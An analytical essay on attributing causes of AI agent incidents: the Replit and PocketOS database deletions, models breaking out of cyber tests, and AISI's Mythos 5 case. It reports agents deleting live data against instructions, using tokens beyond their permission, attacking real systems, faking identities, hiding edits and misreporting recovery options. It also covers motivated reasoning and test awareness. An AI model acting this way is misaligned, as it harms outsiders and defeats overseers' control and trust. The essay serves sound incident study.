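Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent part of July 2025 building an app with Replit's agent, which wrote code from his plain-language descriptions. On 18 July he announced that the agent had deleted his live database during a code freeze, when he had forbidden changes. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 of companies. The agent then told him that it could not restore the data. This was false, because rolling back the database worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025).

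Four things could have caused the deletion, and they are not exclusive:

| Candidate cause | Possible test | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model's conduct | Rerun the situation with the original model and with others | A replication with newer models |
| The agent's permissions | Require approval before it deletes data | The user's description |
| One database for testing and live use | Give the agent a separate test database | The user's description and Replit's fix |
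| The instructions | Vary the wording, or enforce the freeze in software | A few quotations |

The shared database is the easiest cause to assess. If the agent had been confined to a separate test database, the same commands could not have deleted the live data, so the lack of separation was a necessary cause. No rerun is needed to show this. SaaStr calls the lack of separation the biggest issue and admits that nobody there had realised the two databases were the same.

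Replit made the separation automatic, at first in beta, and its chief executive promised Lemkin compensation, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. The model's conduct also mattered, because the database would have survived if the agent had obeyed the freeze. An agent with a separate test database can still ignore instructions, although it will do less damage.

Access to live data is also not enough to cause an accident. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes a team whose coding agents could reach live databases and run commands without approval. Two of the agents deleted tables in them, but these were temporary tables that the developers had meant to rebuild, so the company recorded no security incident. Incident databases leave out such cases, so they cannot show how often this kind of access leads to harm.

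*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) recreated the Replit situation with two newer models, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model ran three times in a commercial coding product and three times in the researchers' own software. Only one of the 12 sessions caused harm, and both models asked for permission in the commercial products. This suggests that a different model might well not have deleted Lemkin's database, but the samples are tiny. A model that caused harm half the time would still complete three sessions without harm one time in eight. The results also do not show how often the agent of July 2025 would have deleted the data.

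A different incident in the same study, involving placeholder files, produced the opposite result. Both products deleted files in every session that recreated the hazard and in none of the control sessions. When different models all make the same mistake, the incident is due more to the situation than to anything peculiar to one model.

### Instructions, cover-up and "panic"

The instructions are hard to assess because the accounts differ. SaaStr writes that the agent ignored eleven warnings in capital letters not to change code. The Register quotes Lemkin's remark about the eleven warnings just after describing a different error, in which the agent filled a database with 4,000 fictional people. After more than 100 hours of work, some warnings may also have dropped out of the text the model could still use. Investigators would need the full prompts to check.

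The fake records can only have been an attempt to hide the deletion if they were created after it. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), which assesses the evidence an insurer would need, describes them as apparently masking the deletion. But in The Register's account, Lemkin was already complaining about fake data and reports before he found the database gone.

The false statement about the rollback may also have an innocent explanation. SaaStr notes that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation, so it may have guessed wrong. The Stack points out that Replit's user guide did describe the feature. If researchers gave the agent this guide and it still denied that rollback was possible, missing information would no longer explain the error.

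Asked about its actions, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" and called the deletion a "catastrophic failure of judgment", according to SFist (2025). This is poor evidence of the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible apology without any reliable record of why it acted. Research has shown that even reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working out what to do, can be unfaithful, so *Deviant Machines* (2026) treats them as accounts rather than reports of motive.

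### A similar deletion with better evidence

In April 2026, an agent in the coding program Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. According to Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), the agent had run into a login problem in a test environment. It then found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume, despite an instruction never to run destructive commands without approval.

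Railway, which hosted the database, published the exact command. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the token gave access to the customer's entire account. Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the interface the agent used deleted the volume immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to that interface. Abdelwahab blames the agent for acting on a misreading of its task, an explanation that serves Railway's interests as the hosting company, but also admits these faults in Railway's product.

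First reports overstated the loss. Cyber Security News wrote that the latest recoverable backup was three months old, but Railway later restored all the data from backups. Similarly, the OECD's AI-generated entry *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to "permanent data loss", although Replit's rollback had worked.

### The records an investigator needs

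Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt methods from accident investigation in aviation and other industries. They distinguish three kinds of cause:

- System factors come from the product's design and training. They include reward signals, system prompts and the software around the model.
- Contextual factors belong to the particular situation, such as an unclear task or excessive access to tools.
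- Cognitive errors are observable failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out an action. The term does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

An incident usually has several kinds of cause. OpenAI's reward signals were a system factor, and Ezell and colleagues use the GPT-4o update as an example. Lemkin's shared database was a contextual factor. The agent's false statement about the rollback was a cognitive error if the agent lacked the right information. The next table condenses Ezell and colleagues' list of useful records and compares it with the public accounts of the three incidents.

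| Record | GPT-4o update | Replit | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| System and user prompts | OpenAI had the system prompt but did not publish it | A few instructions quoted | A few instructions described |
| Reasoning before acting | None, as GPT-4o wrote no separate reasoning trace | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Responses and actions | General description | Screenshots | The delete command |
| Times | Dates of release and withdrawal | Dates of the user's posts | Approximate date |
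| Model version | Identified by date | Not named by SaaStr or The Register | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Changes to the system | Outline of the training changes | Later fixes | Later fixes |
| Tool access and state | Not central | Shared database, but no database log | Scope of the token and behaviour of the delete function |
| Means of rerunning | OpenAI had both versions | No original session published | Model on sale, but no original session published |

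*From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* identifies similar gaps in the Replit evidence, including missing information about the database operations and any human approvals. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026) rebuilt the incident from public reports but had to mark the model's reasoning as opaque and use placeholders for the times.

The records needed to investigate an incident may no longer exist. Ezell and colleagues note that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, with exceptions, and that some Anthropic and OpenAI customers could arrange for nothing to be stored. They recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending that period when an incident needs further investigation. Companies have little incentive to publish what they find, and public incident databases mostly depend on news reports.

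A complete log would still not be enough to identify the cause, because the step that does the damage is often not the step that made the damage likely. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, proposes changing one step in an agent's run, letting the agent continue from there many times and measuring how often the outcome changes. The method found the decisive step in artificial examples where Shah already knew which step it was. On one benchmark, the best methods that only ask a language model to read the log pick the right step about 14% of the time. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the whole field of incident analysis as nascent.

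### Whether "misalignment" adds anything

GPT-4o's sycophancy fits the definition of misalignment used here, since OpenAI had not intended it. But saying that misalignment caused the flattery is circular, because the flattery is itself the misalignment. The reward signals are a more useful explanation because OpenAI can change them. Misalignment becomes a useful explanation when the question is about a further harm. If someone had quit a job after the model praised a bad business plan, the tendency to flatter would be the suspected cause and the decision to quit would be the event. Investigators could ask how often the earlier version would have praised the same plan.

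The term "misalignment" adds nothing to an explanation of Claude Code's decline. A bug deleted the model's reasoning, and fixing it solved that part of the problem without any change to the model. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* gives a similarly narrow explanation for another deletion. A junction is a link that makes one folder appear inside another, so an agent can delete files outside its working folder without any tendency to exceed its instructions.

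The two deleted databases are harder to classify. Both agents did things that the user or the system prompt had forbidden, which fits the definition, but both may also have misunderstood the situation. The PocketOS agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. Even if it did guess this, that does not explain why it used a token from an unrelated file or failed to ask for approval.

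Researchers could separate these explanations by rerunning the agent with one change, telling it plainly that the volume holds live data. If it then left the volume alone, misunderstanding would be the better explanation for the loss. If it still deleted the volume, or kept using the token without permission, that would be evidence of a more general tendency to exceed its authority. The published accounts of the two deletions report no such test on the original sessions, but investigators did rerun models after the cybersecurity test incidents of July 2026.

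## The AI cybersecurity test incidents of July 2026

Within two weeks in the summer of 2026, three organisations disclosed that AI models had attacked real computer systems or people during tests of the models' hacking ability. In a typical test, a model has to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Testers want to know how dangerous the model could be if misused, so they usually switch off the safeguards that stop the released version from helping with attacks.

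On 21 July, OpenAI reported that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. No human had directed the intrusion, and the models were trying to cheat on the test, according to *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), a commentary from the American security think tank CNAS. The news led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which describes how Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the British government, published the third disclosure, *Incident Report*. In AISI's tests, models had also tried to deceive real people.

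### Misalignment or a false belief

The prompts in Anthropic's tests told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. This was false, because someone had misconfigured the test environment and left it connected. The prompts also did not specify which systems the models were allowed to attack. The three incidents were as follows:

- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
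- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted a user's account.
- An internal research model lost access to its target when the test environment shut it down automatically. It then broke into neighbouring systems that belonged to other people, and stopped when it recognised a real company.

Suppose a film company hires a locksmith to break into a flat on a set and tells her that the whole building is part of the set. If she forces a real neighbour's door because she believes this, she has no bad intentions, and much of the blame lies with the company. If she sees the neighbour's post on the doormat and carries on anyway, the false information explains her behaviour less well. The models' behaviour could likewise be explained by a false belief or by misalignment. Developers can address a false belief with accurate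 prompts and sealed networks, but they would need to change the model to address misalignment. As with the deleted databases, researchers can distinguish the two explanations by correcting the belief and rerunning the incident.

In July, Anthropic favoured the explanation that the models falsely believed the internet they were using was simulated, since they had regularly called it a simulation in their reasoning. It described the incidents as closer to operational failures. Anthropic changed its mind in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September. It admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed. It now attributed the conduct to two forms of misalignment, biased reasoning and recklessness. Biased reasoning means interpreting evidence selectively to justify carrying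 on, and recklessness is a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm.

The company also disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so did not work. It tried to give up seven more times, and meanwhile broke into someone else's system. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents as serious.

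### Changing what the models knew

Anthropic's researchers reran the three original incidents by cutting the transcripts off at selected points, editing the information in them and letting the model continue many times. In longer reruns, another model imitated the computer systems' replies. The table shows how some of the edits affected the model's behaviour.

| Model | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
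| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the internet was real | Actions outside the test environment stayed at about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Plain statement that the system was real | Publishing by the original route fell to 0% |
| Internal research model | Reasoning made to begin by stating that the target was real | Backing off rose from 5.5% to 100% |
| Opus 4.7 | Record showing that the company was a real business | Action against the company changed from 69% to 67% |
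| Opus 4.7 | Notice that access was not permitted | Action against the company fell to 23%, most of it only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | Note from the operator forbidding access | Action against the company fell to 0% |

These results suggest a different explanation for each incident. Opus 4.7 had already written in its reasoning that the company was real, so further proof made no difference. Its mistake was to assume that the company had agreed to take part, which it hardly ever questioned. When Anthropic asked whether it was authorised, it said yes in 75% of samples, but when asked who had authorised it, it always conceded that it was not authorised.

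For the internal research model, a false belief does seem to have been a necessary cause, at least from the point where the researchers reran it. When its reasoning opened with a statement that the target was real, the model backed off in 100% of reruns. A neutral opening raised the rate only from 5.5% to 14%, so the content of the statement accounts for most of the rise. But the model had reached the false belief partly through biased reasoning. It interpreted 31% of the evidence it gathered as signs of a real system, while a separate copy that saw each piece on its own did so for 66%. Since the model backed off in only 5.5% of reruns without an added opening, its decision to stop in the original incident may also have been lucky.

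Mythos 5 is the hardest case. When it saw stronger signs that the internet was real, just before it committed to publishing the malicious software, the rate at which it wrote in its reasoning that the internet was real rose from about 11% to 88%, but its behaviour hardly changed. In one rerun it wrote, "looks like the real index… or a very complete simulation… proceeding regardless". Only a plain statement that the system was real stopped it from publishing by the original route, and in 22% of those reruns it then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

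The fraction of attributable risk for the false belief is therefore about 0 with the weaker correction and 1 with the stronger one. Perhaps the weaker correction left some doubt, and the model acted on it. If so, the false belief was necessary, but even a small chance that the internet was simulated was enough for the model to proceed.

The order of events also counts against an honest mistake. The researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether it might be affecting real systems. It acknowledged that it might be in about 88% of answers shortly after it committed to its plan, but in almost none by the time it published the software. If a firm belief that it was in a simulation had led the model to adopt the plan, the belief should have come first, but the model became more certain after it had committed to the plan.

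Anthropic's comparison of evidence seen in and out of context is less conclusive. Separate copies of Mythos 5 judged 79% of the computer outputs from the incident to be likely signs of a real system, whereas the original model clearly described them that way only about 1% of the time. Some of this gap is expected, because the researchers asked the copies directly and the copies had not read a prompt saying there was no internet. Anyone who trusts such a prompt will reasonably interpret a single ambiguous sign as part of the simulation. But the signs accumulated over more than 1,800 actions, and a careful reader would eventually have doubted the prompt.

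The researchers also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 19% of the actions where Mythos 5 referred to a simulation, these tools gave some sign that the model was representing the environment as real. The tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic considers the result inconclusive.

### The independent investigation

Anthropic also commissioned an independent investigation from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR was to examine all four incidents for eight weeks, with an option to extend. The agreement gave METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allowed Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with it. AISI arranged for METR to review its incident as well.

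Apart from a brief investigation of the OpenAI incident, published in August with Redwood Research, another AI safety group, METR does not appear to have published findings on either set of incidents by early December 2026. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) came out in October, but it was based only on a risk report that Anthropic had written in August. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, although it removed nothing from it. The public evidence on Anthropic's incidents therefore still comes from Anthropic, which trained the models.

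### Ten runs out of 122

AISI had more reason to suspect misalignment, because its model had planned and carried out a deception. Between 25 and 28 July, the institute was comparing two practice networks by running seven models on them. Its security team noticed unusual data leaving the test systems on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. Investigators then went through all 122 runs and found 19 actions beyond the scope of the test:

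| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created several fake identities and used them to pressure the maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept. When someone publicly challenged the change, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

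Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. If both models were equally likely to do this and all the runs were independent, there would be only about a 1 in 60 chance of Mythos 5 accounting for at least nine of the ten such runs. But the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. A single unusual run may therefore have led to some of the others.

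This cooperation and the attempt to hide what it had done also set the incident apart from Anthropic's four, in which each model worked alone and none tried to conceal its actions.

AISI acknowledged that its own test had helped to make this possible. Four conditions mattered:

- The models had open access to the internet, which AISI had deliberately allowed so that they could download tools.
- The developers' safeguards against misuse were off.
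- In some runs, an error in the prompt made the task appear to have no solution within its limits.
- Nobody had told the models not to deceive outsiders.

AISI did not know at first how far the model had understood that it was dealing with real people. The institute's technical report, quoted by Willison, describes this as "uncertain". According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the model reasoned that the platform it was using was probably real, but still treated the developers there as part of the test. So it could have honestly believed the developers were not real people, even though it had not mistaken the whole internet for a simulation.

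### Telling the model that its target was real

In October, AISI published the closest thing so far to an attribution study of an AI incident. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Mythos 5 had attacked the maintainer because it did not know who the maintainer was.

An agent on a long task cannot keep its whole history in view, so it periodically replaces the history with a summary and continues from there. The researchers produced such a summary of the original run, up to the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. They then did the following:

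1. They replaced misleading words in the summary, such as "persona" for a real person, with neutral ones.
2. They added up to 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet was real.
3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while a simulator without internet access supplied the replies to its commands.
4. They separately asked the model, in the same situation, whether the attack was within the scope of the test and whether it would harm a real person.

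They ran each model 25 times with each of nine numbers of clarifications, from 0 to 16, or 225 times in all.

With about four or more clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But its attack rate did not change with the number of clarifications, and with all 16 it continued the attack in all 25 reruns. The probability ratio for the missing information is therefore about 1. This is strong evidence against the idea that Mythos 5 attacked only because nobody had told it that the maintainer was real.

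The researchers counted preparing for an attack as continuing it, so some of these reruns ended without an attempt to do harm. The reruns also began after the model had already chosen its target and done most of the work. In complete runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions only about a fifth of the time, and most runs never reached this point. Like the reruns of the rainy week in Colorado, these reruns start from a rare situation and do not show how often it arises.

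The reruns do not establish that Mythos 5 knew it was harming a real person. The researchers put their questions to separate copies of the model, and a question about harm can prompt a model to consider harm. The copies that carried on with the task may never have considered it. Across the models tested, reasoning about real-world harm appeared in only 11–57% of the reruns in which they attacked. Carelessness may therefore explain some of the attacks better than a false belief or a decision to do harm.

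The results also depended on how the question was worded. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three of them, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour.

### Motivated reasoning and dishonesty

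Järviniemi and colleagues also examined how Mythos 5 defended its claim that the maintainer was simulated, and listed 15 kinds of argument they considered clearly invalid. In 90% of its answers, for example, the model cited a file showing that the project used an AI coding assistant, although many human developers use one. In 34% it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was part of the exercise. In 12% it cited the date, 2026, as evidence that the environment was artificial.

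Mythos 5 made such arguments more often than any other model tested, including less capable ones from Anthropic, so a lack of ability does not explain them. All the invalid arguments the researchers found favoured the conclusion that would let the model continue. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect the motive was to complete the task.

The one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it appears. Because the maintainer was real, a bad argument that the maintainer was simulated is easier to notice than a bad argument for the truth. A stronger test would use a simulated target and check whether the model's arguments that it was simulated were equally bad. A model with a general habit of seeing simulations would make such arguments even when they didn't help it finish the task, so researchers should also include tasks that require a real target.

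Mythos 5's answers during the reruns provide better evidence. The researchers questioned it after each turn of the 25 reruns with all 16 clarifications. The longer it worked on the task, the more often it said that the maintainer was simulated, although the available evidence did not support this. Anthropic had seen the same pattern in the incident with the software library.

Anthropic published its own assessment of the AISI incident, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day as AISI's study. Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic considered the conduct severe, and sums it up as overreach and dishonesty, citing the fake identities and the malicious code.

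The two verdicts are compatible. "Dishonest" describes how Mythos 5 treated the people it dealt with, and the fake identities are enough to justify the word. Motivated reasoning is a proposed explanation of how the model came to act that way. It predicts that the model's view of the facts will shift towards whatever allows it to continue, which researchers can test. Calling the conduct dishonest makes no such prediction and does not identify a cause, just as calling GPT-4o sycophantic did not explain why it flattered people.

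Each organisation also had an incentive to blame the other, because AISI had designed the test and Anthropic had developed the model. But AISI had listed its own mistakes in August, and Anthropic judged its model harshly. This makes their agreement more credible, although they were not fully independent, because they shared transcripts and discussed their findings as they worked.

### Newer models and awareness of being tested

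To find out whether the incident was a fluke, AISI also built 100 simulated hacking challenges in which a model could attack someone unrelated to its task. Each challenge started with a summary of failed attempts to solve it, whereas the reruns started in the middle of an attack. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not, the main reason it gave in its reasoning.

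| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
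| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 had low rates, but a model stopped by practical obstacles may attack once it is capable enough to overcome them. Opus 4.8 ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs, so its rate might have been higher in longer tests.

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often, while OpenAI's rate rose from 0% to 32% over three models. If we treat Mythos 5.1 as a version of Mythos 5 without the tendency to attack, the probability ratio is 60/0.3, or 200. But Anthropic's recent models also raised the possibility that they were taking an alignment test (a test of whether they would behave as intended) much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of its runs. This could have lowered Mythos 5.1's attack rate, because a model that behaves well when it recognises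 a test may behave differently elsewhere.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Anthropic had already suggested in September that training had reduced biased reasoning, citing an experiment in which a model trained with more alignment exercises reasoned with less bias in a separate test. Järviniemi and colleagues write that they cannot confidently attribute the lower attack rates to better alignment.

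Suppose Mythos 5.1 never attacks when it suspects a test, and otherwise attacks as often as Mythos 5. For test awareness alone to explain the fall in the attack rate from 60% to 0.3%, Mythos 5.1 would have to suspect a test in 99.5% of runs. That would require almost perfect recognition, so training probably accounts for some of the improvement. This is not conclusive, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

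Awareness can also distort the results in the opposite direction, because a model that thinks its surroundings are fake, but does not suspect that anyone is testing its conduct, may attack more freely than it would in reality. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the simulator had made up the replies to its commands, so its rate of 32% could be too high. Its attacks still broke the limits of its task, but it is much less certain that it would have attacked a real person. For this reason, AISI left the model out of its main analysis of the original incident.

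Most of the other models, including Mythos 5, wrote more often that online services were real than that they were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore think their main findings about Mythos 5 hold. They also advise evaluators not to dismiss bad conduct just because a model wrote that it was in a simulation, since Mythos 5 also wrote that real people were simulated.

Anthropic's simulations showed a much smaller difference between its models. In a hacking challenge that could be solved only by going outside the permitted limits, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The ratio was about 2.7, compared with 60 and 200 in AISI's tests. The simulations presented different temptations from AISI's tests and counted different actions, so how much better the newer models are depends on how researchers define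 the event. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in Anthropic's simulations only after stating that their environment was simulated, so it is uncertain whether they would do so in a real one.

Rerunning the original incidents with other models also gave mixed results. When Anthropic placed Opus 5 at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to publishing malicious software, Opus 5 never took the next step, while Mythos 5 did so about 77% of the time. At the point where the internal research model had begun to attack its neighbours, Opus 5 almost always continued, while Mythos 5 did so about 62% of the time. Each rerun lasted a single turn and followed a history written by another model, so it measures how a model responds to a situation that another model created more than its tendency to get into such a situation.

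### Which causes the investigators isolated

Internet access is the easiest cause to establish because doing so doesn't require rerunning the tests. The models in AISI's and Anthropic's tests could not have reached anyone outside without it. OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated environment, so cutting off access works only if models cannot get around the restriction.

Anthropic checked whether its usual filters, which were missing during the incidents, would have caught the conduct. It found that the filters built into Claude Fable 5, a publicly released model, would have blocked all three July incidents. Whether filters would have blocked AISI's incident is unknown, because Järviniemi and colleagues kept them off in all their experiments to observe the full range of behaviour.

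The lack of an instruction not to attack outsiders mattered a great deal. When Järviniemi and colleagues added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary with 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued in only 3 of 25 reruns, down from 25 of 25. The FAR for the missing prohibition, measured from the moment before the attack, is therefore 1 − 3/25 = 0.88. AISI rightly stresses how worrying the three remaining attacks are. But by the same numbers, a clear prohibition would probably have prevented most of the attacks, whereas facts about the victim prevented none.

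Such an instruction may have to be repeated. In reruns, Anthropic's researchers reminded Mythos 5, near the points where it had acted harmfully, that only the systems named in its task were in scope. It stopped at once in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns after the reminder. It never stopped without a reminder. A prohibition at the start of a task lasting many hours might therefore have had less effect than one added just before the attack.

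Whether the missing prohibition excuses Mythos 5's behavior is a separate question. AISI (2026) describes alignment as including respect for "the limits it has been given", and nobody had explicitly given Mythos 5 this limit. But a person hired to test the security of a practice network would not need a written rule against tricking strangers, and AISI says it had not been clear before that models with alignment training needed one. The prohibition was therefore a missing precaution. Its effectiveness does not rule out misalignment as a cause, because misalignment and the lack of a prohibition could both have been necessary.

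Researchers have not isolated the effect of the apparently unsolvable task. AISI found unsanctioned actions even in runs where the model had the instructions it needed, so the faulty prompt was not necessary for them, though it may have made them more common. AISI could check by comparing the rates with and without the error, but its public account does not report them separately.

When Anthropic's researchers gave its internal research model a way to end a broken task without penalty, the model did so in every rerun within four turns of finding that its target had gone. Having no such way out of an impossible task was therefore a major cause of that incident. Nobody has published the same experiment for Mythos 5 in AISI's test, where letting the model stop would be one of the simplest precautions.

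The origin of the tendency remains unknown. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training had rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusions helped them finish their tasks, but they had no access to Anthropic's training data. Anthropic found examples of biased reasoning during training, but their rate did not rise as training went on, and the company could not identify a single root cause. Its experiment with additional alignment exercises came closest to removing the tendency from an otherwise similar model. Researchers would have to retrain Mythos 5 with such exercises and run both versions through AISI's test from the beginning, without either version recognising the test's purpose, to estimate how much the tendency contributed to the attack on the maintainer.

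## What carries over from weather to AI incidents, and what does not

Retraining Mythos 5 and running the original and retrained versions through AISI's whole test would be the closest AI equivalent of simulating a summer with and without emissions. But AI researchers, unlike climate scientists, do not agree on what to remove.

| | Weather | AI incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Event definition | A measured quantity above a threshold | A list of actions, with another AI model often judging what counts |
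| Counterfactual | The climate without human influence | No agreed equivalent |
| Base rate | Decades of measurements, including ordinary years | Few public counts of uneventful use |
| Mechanism | Settled physics for heat and moisture | Competing hypotheses about training |
| Repeatability | Only in a simulated atmosphere | The actual model, usually in simulated surroundings |
| Stability over time | Slow, measurable change | New models and new settings every few months |
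| Who holds the data | Mostly public bodies | Mostly the developer |

Investigators of AI incidents have a great advantage over climate scientists because they can rerun the system itself. A climate model may be several degrees too warm, but a stored copy of Mythos 5 is the same model that carried out the attack, and only its surroundings are artificial. Another model usually grades the results. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than absolute rates, because a grader that is too strict will be too strict in both conditions. The probability ratio for the Russian heatwave was more trustworthy than the return periods used to calculate it for a similar reason.

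An AI incident is harder to define than a heatwave. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) criticises a study of models that cheated at chess. The study's definition of hacking covered rewriting the position on the board, but also unexpected moves, which may just have been bad ones. Incidents are also hard to count. The AI Incident Database puts all 19 unsanctioned actions by two companies' models in AISI's tests into a single entry, *Incident 1633*, but counting by run would give ten incidents.

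### Missing records and missing physics

Like the simulations of the rainy week in Colorado, reruns do not show how often the situation itself arises. To estimate that frequency, investigators would also need records of uneventful runs. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The search found three incidents in six runs, or about one run in 23,500, but missed the transcripts that contained the fourth incident. Even a complete count would cover only tests, not ordinary use. Anthropic does not know how often users give its models impossible tasks or leave it unclear what the models are allowed to do.

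Weather attribution also relies on physics that applies to every storm, such as the fact that air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming. No comparable rule connects a model's training to its later behaviour. One hypothesis is that models learn to treat their surroundings as fake because the websites they train on usually are. Some of these training tasks had no working solution, and Mythos 5 sometimes guessed passwords or paid with a colleague's card on the grounds that nothing was real. Anthropic estimates that, late in Mythos 5's training, models used this excuse for bad conduct in about 0.14% of episodes in the relevant kinds of task. The figure for Opus 5 was higher, at 0.21%, yet Opus 5 attacked outsiders far less often than Mythos 5 in AISI's simulations, so if the hypothesis is right, something else must also affect how often models do this.

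Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training carries over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they could not test this. Such a difference would explain why Mythos 5 said that an attack would be harmful and then carried it out.

AI systems also change too quickly for a return period to mean much. According to Anthropic, AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its hacking tests, so the conditions of July 2026 may never recur. However, a developer can keep an old model unchanged for years, which nobody could do with the climate of 1976.

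Many groups have reanalysed the Pacific Northwest heatwave because anyone can obtain the temperature data. Anthropic has published the transcript in which Mythos 5 released malicious software, so outsiders can check the company's interpretation. But they would need the model with its safeguards off to repeat the experiments, and the training records to trace the behaviour to its origin. Jurkovic and colleagues, who had only Anthropic's risk report, expect different terms for METR's future reviews.

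### What stands in for a world without misalignment

Climate modellers know how much carbon dioxide to remove from their simulations, because air trapped in old ice shows how much there was before industry. Misalignment is a departure from what people intended, so removing it means deciding what the AI would have done instead. Misti Leon's lawsuit has a similar difficulty, since it depends on how the world would have developed if oil companies had been honest. Researchers can use four substitutes for an aligned model, but they would be answering a somewhat different question with each.

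The easiest comparison is with another model, usually an earlier or later one from the same company. The table shows how much the choice matters in two of Anthropic's simulations. In the hacking challenge described earlier, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. In the other simulation, models had programming tasks that they could finish only by escaping their test environment, and Mythos 5 tried to escape in 59% of runs.

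| Comparison model | Harmful action in hacking challenge | Ratio | Attempted escape in programming tasks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 3.0 | 70% | 0.8 |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 2.1 | 35% | 1.7 |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 6.8 | 26% | 2.3 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 2.5 | 0% | Infinite |

The estimated effect of Mythos 5's distinctive traits depends on the comparison model. They made escape attempts slightly less likely when compared with Sonnet 4.6, but were necessary for all of the attempts when compared with Mythos 5.1. The models also differ in ability, and a weak model may leave outsiders alone only because it cannot register an email account. None of the models is free of misalignment, so comparing Mythos 5 with an older model gives the change between them, not the total effect of misalignment. Similarly, comparing the heat of 2026 with that of 1976 gives the change between those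 years, not the total effect of climate change.

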